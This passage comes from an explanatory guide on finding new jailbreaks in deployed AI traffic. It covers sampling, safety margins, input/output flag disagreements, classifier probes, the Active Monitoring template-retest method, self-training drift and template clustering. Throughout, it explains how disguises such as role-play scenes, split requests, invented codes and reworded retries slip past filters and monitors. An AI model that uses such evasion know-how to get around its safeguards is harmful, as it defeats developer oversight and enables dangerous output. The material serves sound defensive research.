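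Even a random sample gives only a rough answer. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no jailbreaks. If the unflagged traffic contained 3,000 jailbreaks, the formula gives a 95% chance that the sample would have included at least one, so the developer can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than about 3,000 a day. But that limit is three times the total assumed in the example. If the filter caught 997 jailbreaks and missed 3,000, its recall would be about 25%, and the developer might still believe it was 99.7%. To bring the limit down to 100 missed jailbreaks a day, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations without finding a jailbreak.

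A developer can make better use of its reviewers by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. At that rate, 10 million conversations would yield roughly 545,000 that the probe flagged but the system didn't refuse. If those included twenty of the forty innkeeper conversations, a sample of 10,000 of them would have a 31% chance of containing at least one innkeeper conversation.

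These samples can still contribute to an overall estimate if the developer corrects for the heavier sampling. Each jailbreak found in that group would count as about 55 jailbreaks, since the developer samples roughly one in 55 of the group's conversations. But the group won't include techniques that the probe never flags, so part of the sample has to come from the rest of the traffic.

### What a wide safety margin does to the search

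The false positives discussed so far were mistakes, but Anthropic deliberately accepted many for Fable 5. The company says it made the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, much larger than for any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model at the time.

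Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The margin is mostly what it calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. It also blocks some plainly benign work, such as debugging. After the Amazon report in June, the company added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but as a result more routine coding gets flagged.

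Anthropic started with an even wider margin in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because its capabilities could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier, which in its tests cut the number of biology queries rerouted to a weaker model by about 85%. To build it, the company rewrote its rules for permitted and forbidden content, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

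A wide margin probably makes the model safer, but it makes the flags less useful for finding new jailbreaks. If it causes another 0.5% of traffic to be flagged wrongly, the developer in the running example gets 50,000 more false flags a day, and precision falls from 9% to 1.6%. The developer could avoid this by setting a higher threshold for review than for blocking, so that borderline requests are blocked but nobody reads them. However, a new technique may well get a borderline score, and then nobody would review it.

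The margin also changes what users do. A student whose homework question is blocked may reword it until it goes through. Her rewording can look much like an attacker's, and if it works, she has found a minor jailbreak without meaning any harm. More blocking probably leads to more of these innocent bypasses, which the developer has to separate from deliberate attempts to test the filter's limits.

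A wide margin in the filter makes attackers fail more often while they work on a new technique. They have to get past the outer part of the filter before reaching anything dangerous, and each failure may leave a flag. If their first success is only a minor jailbreak, the AI developer has a chance to find the technique before it works on a harmful request. That chance may be small, because the answer to a minor jailbreak is probably harmless and gives a reviewer little reason to investigate.

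Narrowing the margin removes many false flags at once. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that security researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones, and the biology update shows why this can help. If the narrower classifier caught as much real misuse as before, cutting flags by 85% would make each remaining flag between six and seven times as likely to be real. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use biology, but gives no figure for how much the classifier misses.

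Someone who disguises a harmful question as a student's question is now more likely to get an answer from Fable 5 without being flagged. To find out how often that happens, Anthropic would have to sample the biology conversations that its classifier now lets through.

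## Harmful answers as evidence that the input filter missed something

An attacker can get past an input filter by changing how a request looks. The innkeeper scene can turn a question about breaking into computers into small talk between two characters. But the answer is useful to the attacker only if the innkeeper explains how to break into a computer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a disguised harmful question that succeeds only if the answer is relevant to the original question, detailed and accurate. A useful answer therefore tends to look harmful even when the prompt doesn't, so a developer can find the prompt by looking for the harmful answer.

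### Four combinations of flags

Suppose a developer scores both the prompt and the answer of every conversation. Each can be flagged or not, which gives four combinations.

| Prompt | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | A recognisable harmful request that the model answered |
| Flagged | Not flagged | A refusal, or a harmless prompt that the input filter misjudged |
| Not flagged | Flagged | A disguised request, a lapse by the model, or a harmless answer that the output filter misjudged |
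| Not flagged | Not flagged | An ordinary conversation, or a jailbreak that fooled both filters |

If the input filter blocks everything it flags, the first two rows stay empty because the model never answers. They have entries only when the filter flags an input without blocking it, as the lightweight first stage does in Cunningham and colleagues' system.

Developers looking for new jailbreaks learn the most from conversations in which the input filter passed the prompt but the answer was flagged as harmful, because a safeguard may have failed there.

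Two sets of experiments suggest that this combination is common when a technique is new. Piet and colleagues built 2,800 prompts using two published methods that generate jailbreaks automatically, neither of which was in their detector's training data. About 2,120 of the prompts got a harmful answer from Mistral, and the detector, which reads only prompts, missed roughly 1,870 of those. The prompts reused just 56 pieces of generated text, and Mistral is easier to jailbreak than most commercial models, so the exact share means little. Still, a developer who looked only at flagged prompts would have missed most of the successful attacks.

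In the other experiment, from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested ways to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They had a model rewrite each request as part of a story and used another model to check that the answer was still harmful. Their chosen detector missed 8.6% of the plain requests and 42% of the disguised ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to judge the same prompts, missed 8.6% and 21%. Because the team checked for harmful answers when building the test, the results can't show how often a disguise also hides the harm in the answer.

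Researchers don't always separate harmful answers to harmless-looking requests from ordinary conversations. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) sorted 2.2 million conversations by whether the user's and the model's messages were toxic. They counted 36,288 conversations as successful jailbreaks because both sides were toxic, and 73,941 as failed ones because only the user was. They labeled the rest "Normal", including conversations where only the model was toxic, so they would have given that label to a jailbreak that hid its request well.

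Such conversations did exist in WildChat, one of their main sources. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that in April and May 2023 a larger share of answers than of prompts was flagged as toxic. Each answer belongs to one prompt, so some of the flagged answers must have followed prompts that weren't flagged.

### From two scores to a list worth reading

To find these conversations, the developer first scores the answers, a task well suited to offline monitoring. In their attack tests, Sharma and colleagues measured how much useful detail an answer contained. A language model listed the points that a full answer to each test question would include, and a grader counted how many the answer contained. This method is harder to use on live traffic, where nobody knows the real question in advance, so it makes more sense as a second check on answers that a general classifier has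 already flagged.

Next, the developer matches each answer's score to the score of its prompt. It helps to store the scores as well as the flags. Suppose the input filter flags anything above 0.5. If a prompt that scored 0.48 led to a harmful answer, a slightly lower threshold would have caught it. If the prompt scored 0.02, far below the threshold, the technique is more likely to be new.

The developer can then collect the disagreements. Write $s_{\text{in}}$ for the prompt's score and $s_{\text{out}}$ for the answer's. The set to examine is every conversation where

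$$s_{\text{in}} < a \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{out}} > b.$$

A lower $a$ removes the near misses, and a higher $b$ removes answers that are only mildly suspicious. Neither cutoff has to match the threshold for blocking.

Many of the disagreements will have ordinary explanations. A company that moderates a forum may paste in abusive posts and ask the model to summarise them. A novelist may get a violent chapter from an innocent outline. After reviewers have seen a few dozen of these, the developer can write rules to set them aside, along with answers that repeat a known template. It should still check a sample of what the rules remove, since an attacker could use the forum company's account or copy the novelist's style. The developer then tests whether the prompt in each remaining conversation works with other harmful questions, before passing the conversations to reviewers.

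Piet and colleagues start their search for new jailbreaks by examining every harmful answer, whether or not their prompt detector flagged the prompt. They decided against using the detector to choose which conversations to examine because the search would then miss any jailbreaks the detector missed.

### What the flagged answers in WildChat turned out to be

The WildChat count described earlier is a small trial of answer flags on real conversations. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in the roughly 1,200 prompts they read, or about one in 22, compared with one in 365 across the whole collection. The answer check made the search about 16 times more efficient, but more than 95% of the prompts they read were not jailbreaks.

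Piet and colleagues don't break down the other 1,146 or so, but they analysed the false alarms in a later test with the same model and moderation tool. Some came from harmless answers containing words such as "wound" or "abuse". Others came from openly harmful requests that Mistral answered even though they used no jailbreak.

Lapses of this second kind probably account for most of the 1,146. In the team's tests, the moderation tool wrongly flagged 1.14% of harmless answers, which would come to about 225 false alarms if the rate held for WildChat. That would leave around 900 answers that were toxic. Many may have been explicit stories, since Zhao and colleagues found that 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat were sexual.

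Checking each harmful answer against the input filter's score for the request should help here, because the filter would flag many of the openly harmful requests. Removing those would leave a shorter list, probably with a higher share of disguised requests, though Piet and colleagues didn't test this.

The 4.5% also depends on the choice of Mistral. The users were originally talking to OpenAI's models, so a jailbreak that worked on those models but failed on Mistral would not have been counted. A commercial model with stronger safety training should give fewer harmful answers when no jailbreak is used, but fewer jailbreaks would work on it too, so its share could be higher or lower.

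### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Separate input and output classifiers are convenient for finding disagreements, but each lacks information that the other has. An input classifier can miss a request that an attacker has split up and scattered through a long, harmless-looking text. An output classifier can miss an answer in which the model follows the prompt's instructions to use innocent words for dangerous things. Sharma and colleagues expected this second problem and trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code. An attacker who got both the request and the code past the input classifier could then get the coded answer past the output classifier too.

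Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack both their exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, and the older pair of classifiers. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older pair and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The new rate is less than half the old one, but the difference could be luck, because the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts. The time needed to find the most successful attacks is a better sign of improvement. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

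Cunningham and colleagues also noticed that scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the model put the pieces back together. Developers can use this to find new jailbreaks as well as to block them. The exchange classifier is the input classifier applied to a longer text. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and answer together as the answer arrives, so a developer can store the score from before the answer begins and the highest score after that. If the score jumps from near zero to near one, the answer revealed something that the prompt had hidden. The comparison is cleaner than one between two different classifiers because the same model produced both scores.

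If the developer stores only the final verdict, the log shows that the system stopped a harmful exchange, but not whether it would have detected the harm from the prompt alone.

### Probes of the model's internal activity

The linear probe described earlier works from the thousands of numbers that a language model computes for every token. Its estimate at token $t$ that the exchange is harmful is

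$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \phi_t + b),$$

where $\phi_t$ is the list of internal numbers, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The extra work is tiny. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion.

Training a probe to score an answer as it appears is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If training penalized low harm scores on those openings, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrated the training on the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag.

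They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, nearly as few as against a classifier that uses much more compute. These were recorded attacks, however, so nobody was adjusting them to beat the probe.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final two-stage system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system averages the probe's and text classifier's scores, weighting them 0.55 and 0.45 respectively. If the probe's score is high and the classifier's is low, the average can fall below the threshold and the exchange goes through. That may be the right decision for the user, but the disagreement is still worth recording.

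Such a detector can easily fail on text unlike its training data, as Google found with its probes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in prompts that were often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. One standard design missed 88% of the hidden requests. Another design, trained on the same kind of data, looked for the most suspicious short stretch of text and missed only 3%. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the study covers only prompts and leaves probes on the model's answers to future work.

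Research on smaller models suggests that jailbreak prompts may leave recognisable patterns inside a model before it answers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) recorded the internal numbers of several open models as they processed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The two groups separated clearly. They then took a Llama model whose safety training had been removed and made it skip the layers where the pattern was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts. A developer could hardly accept disrupting 6% of harmless prompts, so the result is more interesting as a clue for detecting jailbreaks. It is unclear whether a new technique would leave the same pattern as the known ones.

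*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines separate prompt and response classifiers for diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer at once instead of writing it word by word. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The combination scored highest on two models (0.997 and 0.995) and matched the prompt classifier on a third. But each classifier alone scored above 0.98, so the test could show only a small gain from combining them.

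### Harmful answers that look harmless

This method fails if the answer looks harmless too, which can happen when the harm depends on what the user does with the text. For example, a stranger could commit fraud by sending staff the same request to confirm their payroll details that the payroll office would send. An exchange classifier may detect the purpose from the prompt, but only if the user has revealed it there.

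Attackers can also hide the harm by having the model encode its answer. A developer can decode standard computer encodings before scoring the answer, but only someone who has read the prompt can understand a code invented there. Such disguises make the model's answers worse, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find some that do so less.

Answers about computer security are hard to classify because code that tests for a flaw can look the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 0.3% of ordinary prompts. Those figures are for prompts, but answers probably lead to similar errors. If the developer raises the flagging threshold to spare security professionals, it will miss bypasses like the one Amazon's researchers reported for Fable 5, which produced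 results that looked much like routine security work.

The output filter may also be designed to detect the wrong kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues ran two common toxicity tools over WildChat's answers. At least one tool flagged 6.58% of the answers, but only 2.5% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most of the flags were correct, so each tool missed a lot of toxic text. A tool that mostly finds sexual content may also not flag a calm, polite explanation of how to make a toxin.

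### Refusals and interrupted answers

When a jailbreak fails, the model usually refuses, so a search based on harmful answers won't find the attempt. Zhao and colleagues looked at the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in WildChat, most of them copied from the internet. The most widely used prompt, with 531 users, led to a flagged answer only 15.8% of the time, while the most successful one did so 71% of the time.

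Piet and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because the model is already robust against a jailbreak that doesn't work, and one that works and becomes popular will probably produce a harmful answer in a later use. Their argument holds for popular templates. If each use has a 15.8% chance of producing a flagged answer, forty independent uses have about a 99.9% chance of producing at least one. The same reasoning applies when people first try the innkeeper scene with a harmless question, since somebody will eventually ask a harmful one.

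Failed jailbreak attempts are still useful to a developer. They show which techniques people are working on, and a template that fails on today's model may work on the next one. A developer who discards every conversation in which the model refused will lose the early drafts of jailbreaks that later succeed.

An output filter that stops an answer mid-stream leaves a partial record. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the customer's software receives the text written so far, a stop reason of "refusal", and a category and explanation. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* adds that customers still get a usage count and are billed for the tokens produced before the cut. An interrupted answer can therefore show that the model had begun to comply, and roughly how far it got.

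Interrupting the answer also leaves less evidence. The filter is designed to predict harm early, so it may stop the model before the answer contains anything useful to an attacker. A reviewer then sees only a friendly opening from the innkeeper and has to guess whether the rest would have been dangerous or just harmless role-play. To find out, the developer would have to run the prompt again somewhere the answer can't reach the user.

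Anthropic may keep flagged chats even under zero data retention, so a live flag on a suspicious answer can at least preserve a conversation whose prompt looked innocent.

The user's next attempt may appear elsewhere in the logs. Anthropic tells programmers to remove or reword the message that triggered a refusal, or to clear the conversation, because the model will otherwise keep refusing. It also describes how to retry the request on a different model. The next request may therefore contain a reworded innkeeper scene but not the version that failed. Unless the developer links the two requests through the account, it will see a blocked answer and, separately, what looks like an ordinary conversation.

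## Testing whether a suspicious prompt is a reusable jailbreak

If the innkeeper prompt has led to a harmful answer, the developer still doesn't know whether the scene caused it. The model might have answered the same question if the user had asked it plainly, or the scene might work only for that question. A developer can find out by putting other harmful questions into the same scene and checking how many the model answers.

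Piet and colleagues built a monitoring system around this experiment to back up an ordinary prompt classifier that retrains itself every week. They tested both on a benchmark they made for the purpose.

### A benchmark made from votes

The team combined three public sources into a set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. Real traffic from an AI company would have been the best test, but privacy restrictions kept the team from using it.

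About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. Votes aren't uses, so the team had to simulate how the templates spread. From 188 archived copies of the site, they estimated each template's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day, and then drew ten jailbreaks a day at random. Each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice, who picks whatever is well known, or an experienced user, who picks whatever is trending. With $m$ templates on the site and $v_i$ net votes for template $i$, the chance of drawing template $i$ is

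$$\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_m}, \qquad \phi_i = \begin{cases} \max(v_i,\, 0) & \text{for a novice} \\ \max(dv_i/dt,\, 0) & \text{for an experienced user} \end{cases}$$

where $dv_i/dt$ is how fast the template is gaining votes.

The other 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. Its labels were poor, and the team removed 1,036 supposed jailbreaks that were long stories written to get explicit content and couldn't be reused for other requests. Most of the prompts they kept contained no harmful request, so they added a different one to each to stop detectors from memorising common phrases. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, after the hand check that found 54 jailbreaks there.

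The benchmark is probably easier than live traffic in two ways. The 3,000 samples from JailbreakChat reuse only 74 templates, so a detector that has learned a template gets many more chances to recognise it. The team also dated each template's first appearance to the day its votes peaked and ignored everything earlier, so their simulation leaves out the period when only a few people are using a new template, which is when a developer would most like to find it.

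### Drift and weekly retraining

Piet and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, to classify prompts. They used human-labelled data from the first month, then left the model unchanged for the other nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as jailbreaks changed, a problem researchers call drift.

The detector's confidence fell slowly, which suggested a remedy called self-training that requires no human labelling after the first month. At the end of each week, the current detector labels all the prompts that arrived. The team treats these labels as correct, adds them to the earlier data, and trains a new detector on everything. If someone turns the innkeeper into a ship's doctor, the old detector may still recognise enough of the prompt to flag it. The new detector is then trained on the ship's doctor version too, and may recognise a later variation that the old one would have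 missed.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Human labels gave no advantage. Monthly retraining also worked in the last month of data, when the self-trained detector reached 99.7% at the lower false positive rate, compared with 94.5% for the fixed detector.

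The results were much worse when people labelled only the first week. The self-trained detector then couldn't get its false positive rate down to 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, its recall was 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on human labels. At 1%, its recall was 97.5%, slightly lower than if the team had never retrained it. The team also tried to save money by starting with a full month of labels but retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. Recall at 1% false positives then fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, again just below the detector that was never retrained.

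A likely reason is that the detector's mistakes feed back into the training. If the current detector misses a jailbreak that uses a new technique, it labels the prompt "harmless", and next week's detector trains on that label. Slow drift causes few such mistakes, but a sudden change in technique could cause many. Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail in that case, so they added a method that doesn't depend on what earlier jailbreaks looked like.

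### How Active Monitoring works

They call this method Active Monitoring. It has four steps:

1. Keep a prompt only if a moderation tool flags the model's answer as harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the prompt into a template and a payload.
3. Put ten known harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and run each resulting prompt.
4. Count the different kinds of harm in the answers, and call the template a jailbreak if there are at least five.

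The first step is mainly there to save money, because every retest needs ten more answers. If the tool flagged 1% of conversations, the developer would have to generate 10% more answers for the retests.

For the second step, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and gave it a few worked examples. The model returns the template, with a placeholder for the payload, and a copy of the payload, so that if one is wrong the other may still be usable. It separated 95% of test prompts correctly. The larger GPT-4o separated 98% correctly, but the team chose GPT-4o mini because it is faster and cheaper.

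The ten requests in the third step each ask for a different kind of harm. The team chose requests that two open models, Mistral and Vicuna, consistently refused when asked plainly but answered when a well-known jailbreak was added. If the models had also answered the plain requests, a harmful answer would be little evidence that the template worked. *Beyond AUROC*, a 2026 evaluation of jailbreak detectors, reports a related problem with one set of published attacks, whose prompts all shared one underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. The researchers therefore built 850 prompts with different requests, and also tested the requests without the added text.

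The score in the fourth step is the number of distinct kinds of harm,

$$\text{score}(e) = \bigl|\{\, c(M(e \parallel q_i)) : i = 1, \dots, 10 \,\}\bigr|,$$

where $e$ is the template, $q_i$ is one of the ten requests, $M$ is the model and $c$ is the kind of harm that the moderation tool finds in the answer. Harmless answers don't count.

The score counts distinct kinds of harm because counting harmful answers would be misleading. Suppose the innkeeper prompt is a long story about a poisoning, and the model ignores each new question and continues the story. All ten answers may be harmful, but they contain the same kind of harm, so the score is 1. If the prompt isn't a jailbreak and the model refuses every question, the score is 0. A strong universal jailbreak should score close to 10 because the model answers each question and each answer contains a different kind of harm.

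### What Active Monitoring caught

On the full benchmark, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had led to harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1%, the miss rate, as the share caught.) Active Monitoring caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months.

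The weekly retrained detector did better on this benchmark but far worse on techniques it had never been trained on. Piet and colleagues tested both systems on GCG and AutoDAN, the two automated attack methods that generated the 2,800 prompts in the previous section.

| Attack | Prompts | Led to a harmful answer | Of those, caught by Active Monitoring | Of those, caught by the retrained detector |
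|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |

Active Monitoring's misses came from the second step, where the language model often failed to separate the request from the nonsense in the generated prompts. Separating the two better might catch more jailbreaks without requiring new examples of them.

The team also used Active Monitoring to check everything the retrained detector had passed as harmless. This raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Of the jailbreaks the detector had missed, 57% had led to harmful answers, and Active Monitoring caught 75% of those. These percentages would fit only seven missed jailbreaks, with four leading to harmful answers and Active Monitoring catching three of those four. The results on GCG and AutoDAN are better evidence that the two methods complement each other.

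The retest probably removed about five in six of the false alarms left by the answer check. In the WildChat hand check, Mistral gave flagged answers to about 1,146 harmless prompts, and a final false positive rate of 1% would leave about 197 false alarms. If the retest also kept nearly all of the 54 real jailbreaks, about one in five of the remaining prompts would be a jailbreak, compared with one in 22 before the retest.

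One of the odd false alarms that remained came from a user who had asked for a short summary of research on parents' awareness of child abuse. The moderation tool flagged the summary, apparently because of its subject. GPT-4o mini then treated the research text as the payload and the instruction to summarise in few words as the "template". When that instruction was placed before the ten harmful requests, Mistral evidently answered enough of them for the prompt to count as a jailbreak.

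A 1% false positive rate is too high for automatic action on live traffic. Piet and colleagues suggest using Active Monitoring to flag possible new threats for analysts, who could add confirmed jailbreaks to the other detector's training data.

### Jailbreaks that the retest misses

The retest rejects narrow jailbreaks by design. A template that works for only one request can't produce five kinds of harm, so it is grouped with the false alarms, even if that request is very dangerous. The developer should at least keep a separate list of the prompts that fail the retest, and review the ones whose original answers were most harmful.

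Some broad jailbreaks would also fail this test. A template that worked for every question about chemical weapons but for nothing else might produce only one kind of harm. A developer worried about such weapons could test with ten requests about them, but it would then need another way to check that each answer addressed the new request rather than the original one.

The result of a retest also depends on the model used. Piet and colleagues ran all their retests on Mistral 7B, and a template that works there may fail on a better-protected model. Some jailbreaks in the benchmark were also nearly as long as the most text Mistral can process, so it produced little or no answer. AI developers can avoid both problems by retesting on the model that gave the original answer. They can also run their stored templates on each new model before release to find old jailbreaks that have started to work.

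Both methods cover only jailbreaks that fit in a single message. If a user leads the model to a harmful answer over ten messages, the last message may contain no template to extract. The team also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who knew about it could write a scene so closely tied to the request that no program could separate the two. But that jailbreak would be harder to reuse, so the retest might still discourage people from sharing universal templates.

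The benchmark is also old, with templates from 2023, when people shared jailbreaks openly and voted on them. If attackers now keep their best templates private or have software generate new ones, jailbreaks may change faster than they did on JailbreakChat, and self-training may work less well.

### Holding out whole strategies

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector could catch jailbreaks that used a strategy missing from its training data. The team trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to recognise jailbreaks. It caught 98.3% of them when the data was split at random into training and test sets. The team then held out five strategies, one at a time. The detector caught all the prompts that told the target model to act as a superior model or claimed special access to it, 96% of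 role-play prompts, 96% of prompts that asked the model to simulate being jailbroken, and 92% of prompts that made a moral argument for breaking the rules.

These figures are far higher than the retrained detector's 10% and 14% on the automated attacks, but the held-out strategies weren't very different from the rest. Three of the five are related, so when one of those was held out, the detector still learned from the other two. Hawkins and colleagues also labeled most of the jailbreaks by strategy using classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some examples of each held-out strategy probably stayed in the training data. The detector did worst on moral arguments, which the researchers considered the most distinctive of the five strategies.

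The jailbreaks also had many words in common, including "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "jailbreak" and "guidelines". Many jailbreaks from 2023 openly discuss the AI and its rules, whatever their strategy, which can help a detector recognise even strategies it hasn't been trained on. The innkeeper scene contains none of these words.

Detectors can also learn which collection a prompt came from. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, then compared ordinary tests with tests on a whole dataset left out of training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that the probe scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt fell from 99.6% to 91.2%. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

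Fomin also found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector can classify a prompt correctly by recognising its source. Piet and colleagues' detector could have done the same, because its jailbreaks came from two collections, mostly with harmful requests pasted in by the researchers, while its harmless prompts came from WildChat. Part of its 99.7% recall may reflect that difference.

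### Follow-up work in 2026

Several newer systems are designed to keep detectors up to date. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one that automatically collects new examples from published jailbreak datasets and research papers, for instance every week or month. This keeps the system from training on its own mistakes, but it can't learn a jailbreak template that nobody has published.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for unfamiliar techniques before the model answers. They assume that the developer already has a stream of attack prompts and wants to know whether any known technique explains them. For each prompt $x$ and known technique $k$, they use the model's internal numbers to calculate $p_k(x)$, roughly the share of stored prompts from that technique that are at least as unusual for it as $x$. A small value means that the technique explains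 the prompt badly. They then average over the last ten prompts and take the best explanation:

$$C_t = \min_k \; \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(x_r).$$

The system raises an alarm if $C_t$ stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. An attacker who switches between two known techniques should therefore not trigger a lasting alarm, because one of those techniques will soon explain the recent prompts well.

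This method detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources. A version that used the stream's whole history detected 64.8%, but older prompts could keep affecting its decisions after the attacker changed technique. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing filter, the combination caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded.

Their approach doesn't need a harmful answer or a clean split between template and payload, so it could help where Active Monitoring fails. But it doesn't test whether the new technique works with other requests, and it needs about twelve prompts after a switch. Qian and colleagues note that mixing two known techniques in the same window can cause a false alarm. In live traffic, where many people's prompts arrive together, a developer would probably have to sort the attack prompts by account first.

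*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an updating system that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses in production. Sangfor considers automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable because the techniques vary so much. Its staff instead collect them from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and forums, and supply at least 30 examples of each.

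To produce training data, language models then work out how the technique (the template) rewrites a request (the payload), and apply the same rewriting to other requests, both harmful and harmless. The harmless examples are important because a detector trained only on harmful role-play might block all role-play. Before one update, Sangfor's filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 1.7%.

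An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's old manual process. Ming and colleagues also compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when prompts look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two kinds of misinformation prompts because they were written in ordinary language.

Unlike the self-training detector, Sangfor's system starts an update only after a person confirms the threat. Ming and colleagues kept this step to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data. By the company's count, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026, all of them in single requests or single exchanges. It failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are also weak in such languages.

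## Grouping near-identical prompts into jailbreak families

A retest covers one prompt at a time, so if forty people send the innkeeper scene, the developer could run the same experiment forty times and give a reviewer forty reports about one template. Grouping the prompts first saves most of that work. It also shows how many people are using the template and when they started.

A jailbreak family is a group of prompts that share a template or technique, even if they ask for different things. Prompts built on the same template share most of their words, so a program can match them by comparing text. Prompts that share only a technique are much harder to group because they may have hardly any words in common.

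### Matching shared wording

Exact matching is sometimes enough, because many users copy a jailbreak word for word from the internet, as Zhao and colleagues found in WildChat. But it fails when two users put different questions into the innkeeper scene.

Near-exact matching compares small pieces of text. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large datasets, teaches the standard method. A program first cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words or characters. With five-word shingles, "the innkeeper wipes the bar and smiles" has three, the first being "the innkeeper wipes the bar". If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of shingles in two prompts, their Jaccard similarity is

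$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles found in either.

Suppose two prompts use the same template of $t$ words, and each ends with its own payload of $p$ words. They share the $t-4$ shingles that lie wholly inside the template, and each payload adds $p$ shingles of its own. If nothing else matches,

$$J = \frac{t-4}{t-4+2p}.$$

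Two prompts that share a 300-word innkeeper scene but end with different 15-word questions have a $J$ of about 0.91. If the shared scene is only 30 words long, $J$ falls to 0.46. Two unrelated 300-word scenes that end with the same question have a $J$ of about 0.02, so this method groups long prompts by template, and the question has almost no effect.

Comparing every pair of prompts can be slow. At a million comparisons a second, the speed Leskovec assumes, comparing the 10,996 flagged prompts in the running example takes about a minute. The day's full 10 million prompts form 50 trillion pairs, which would take more than a year to compare.

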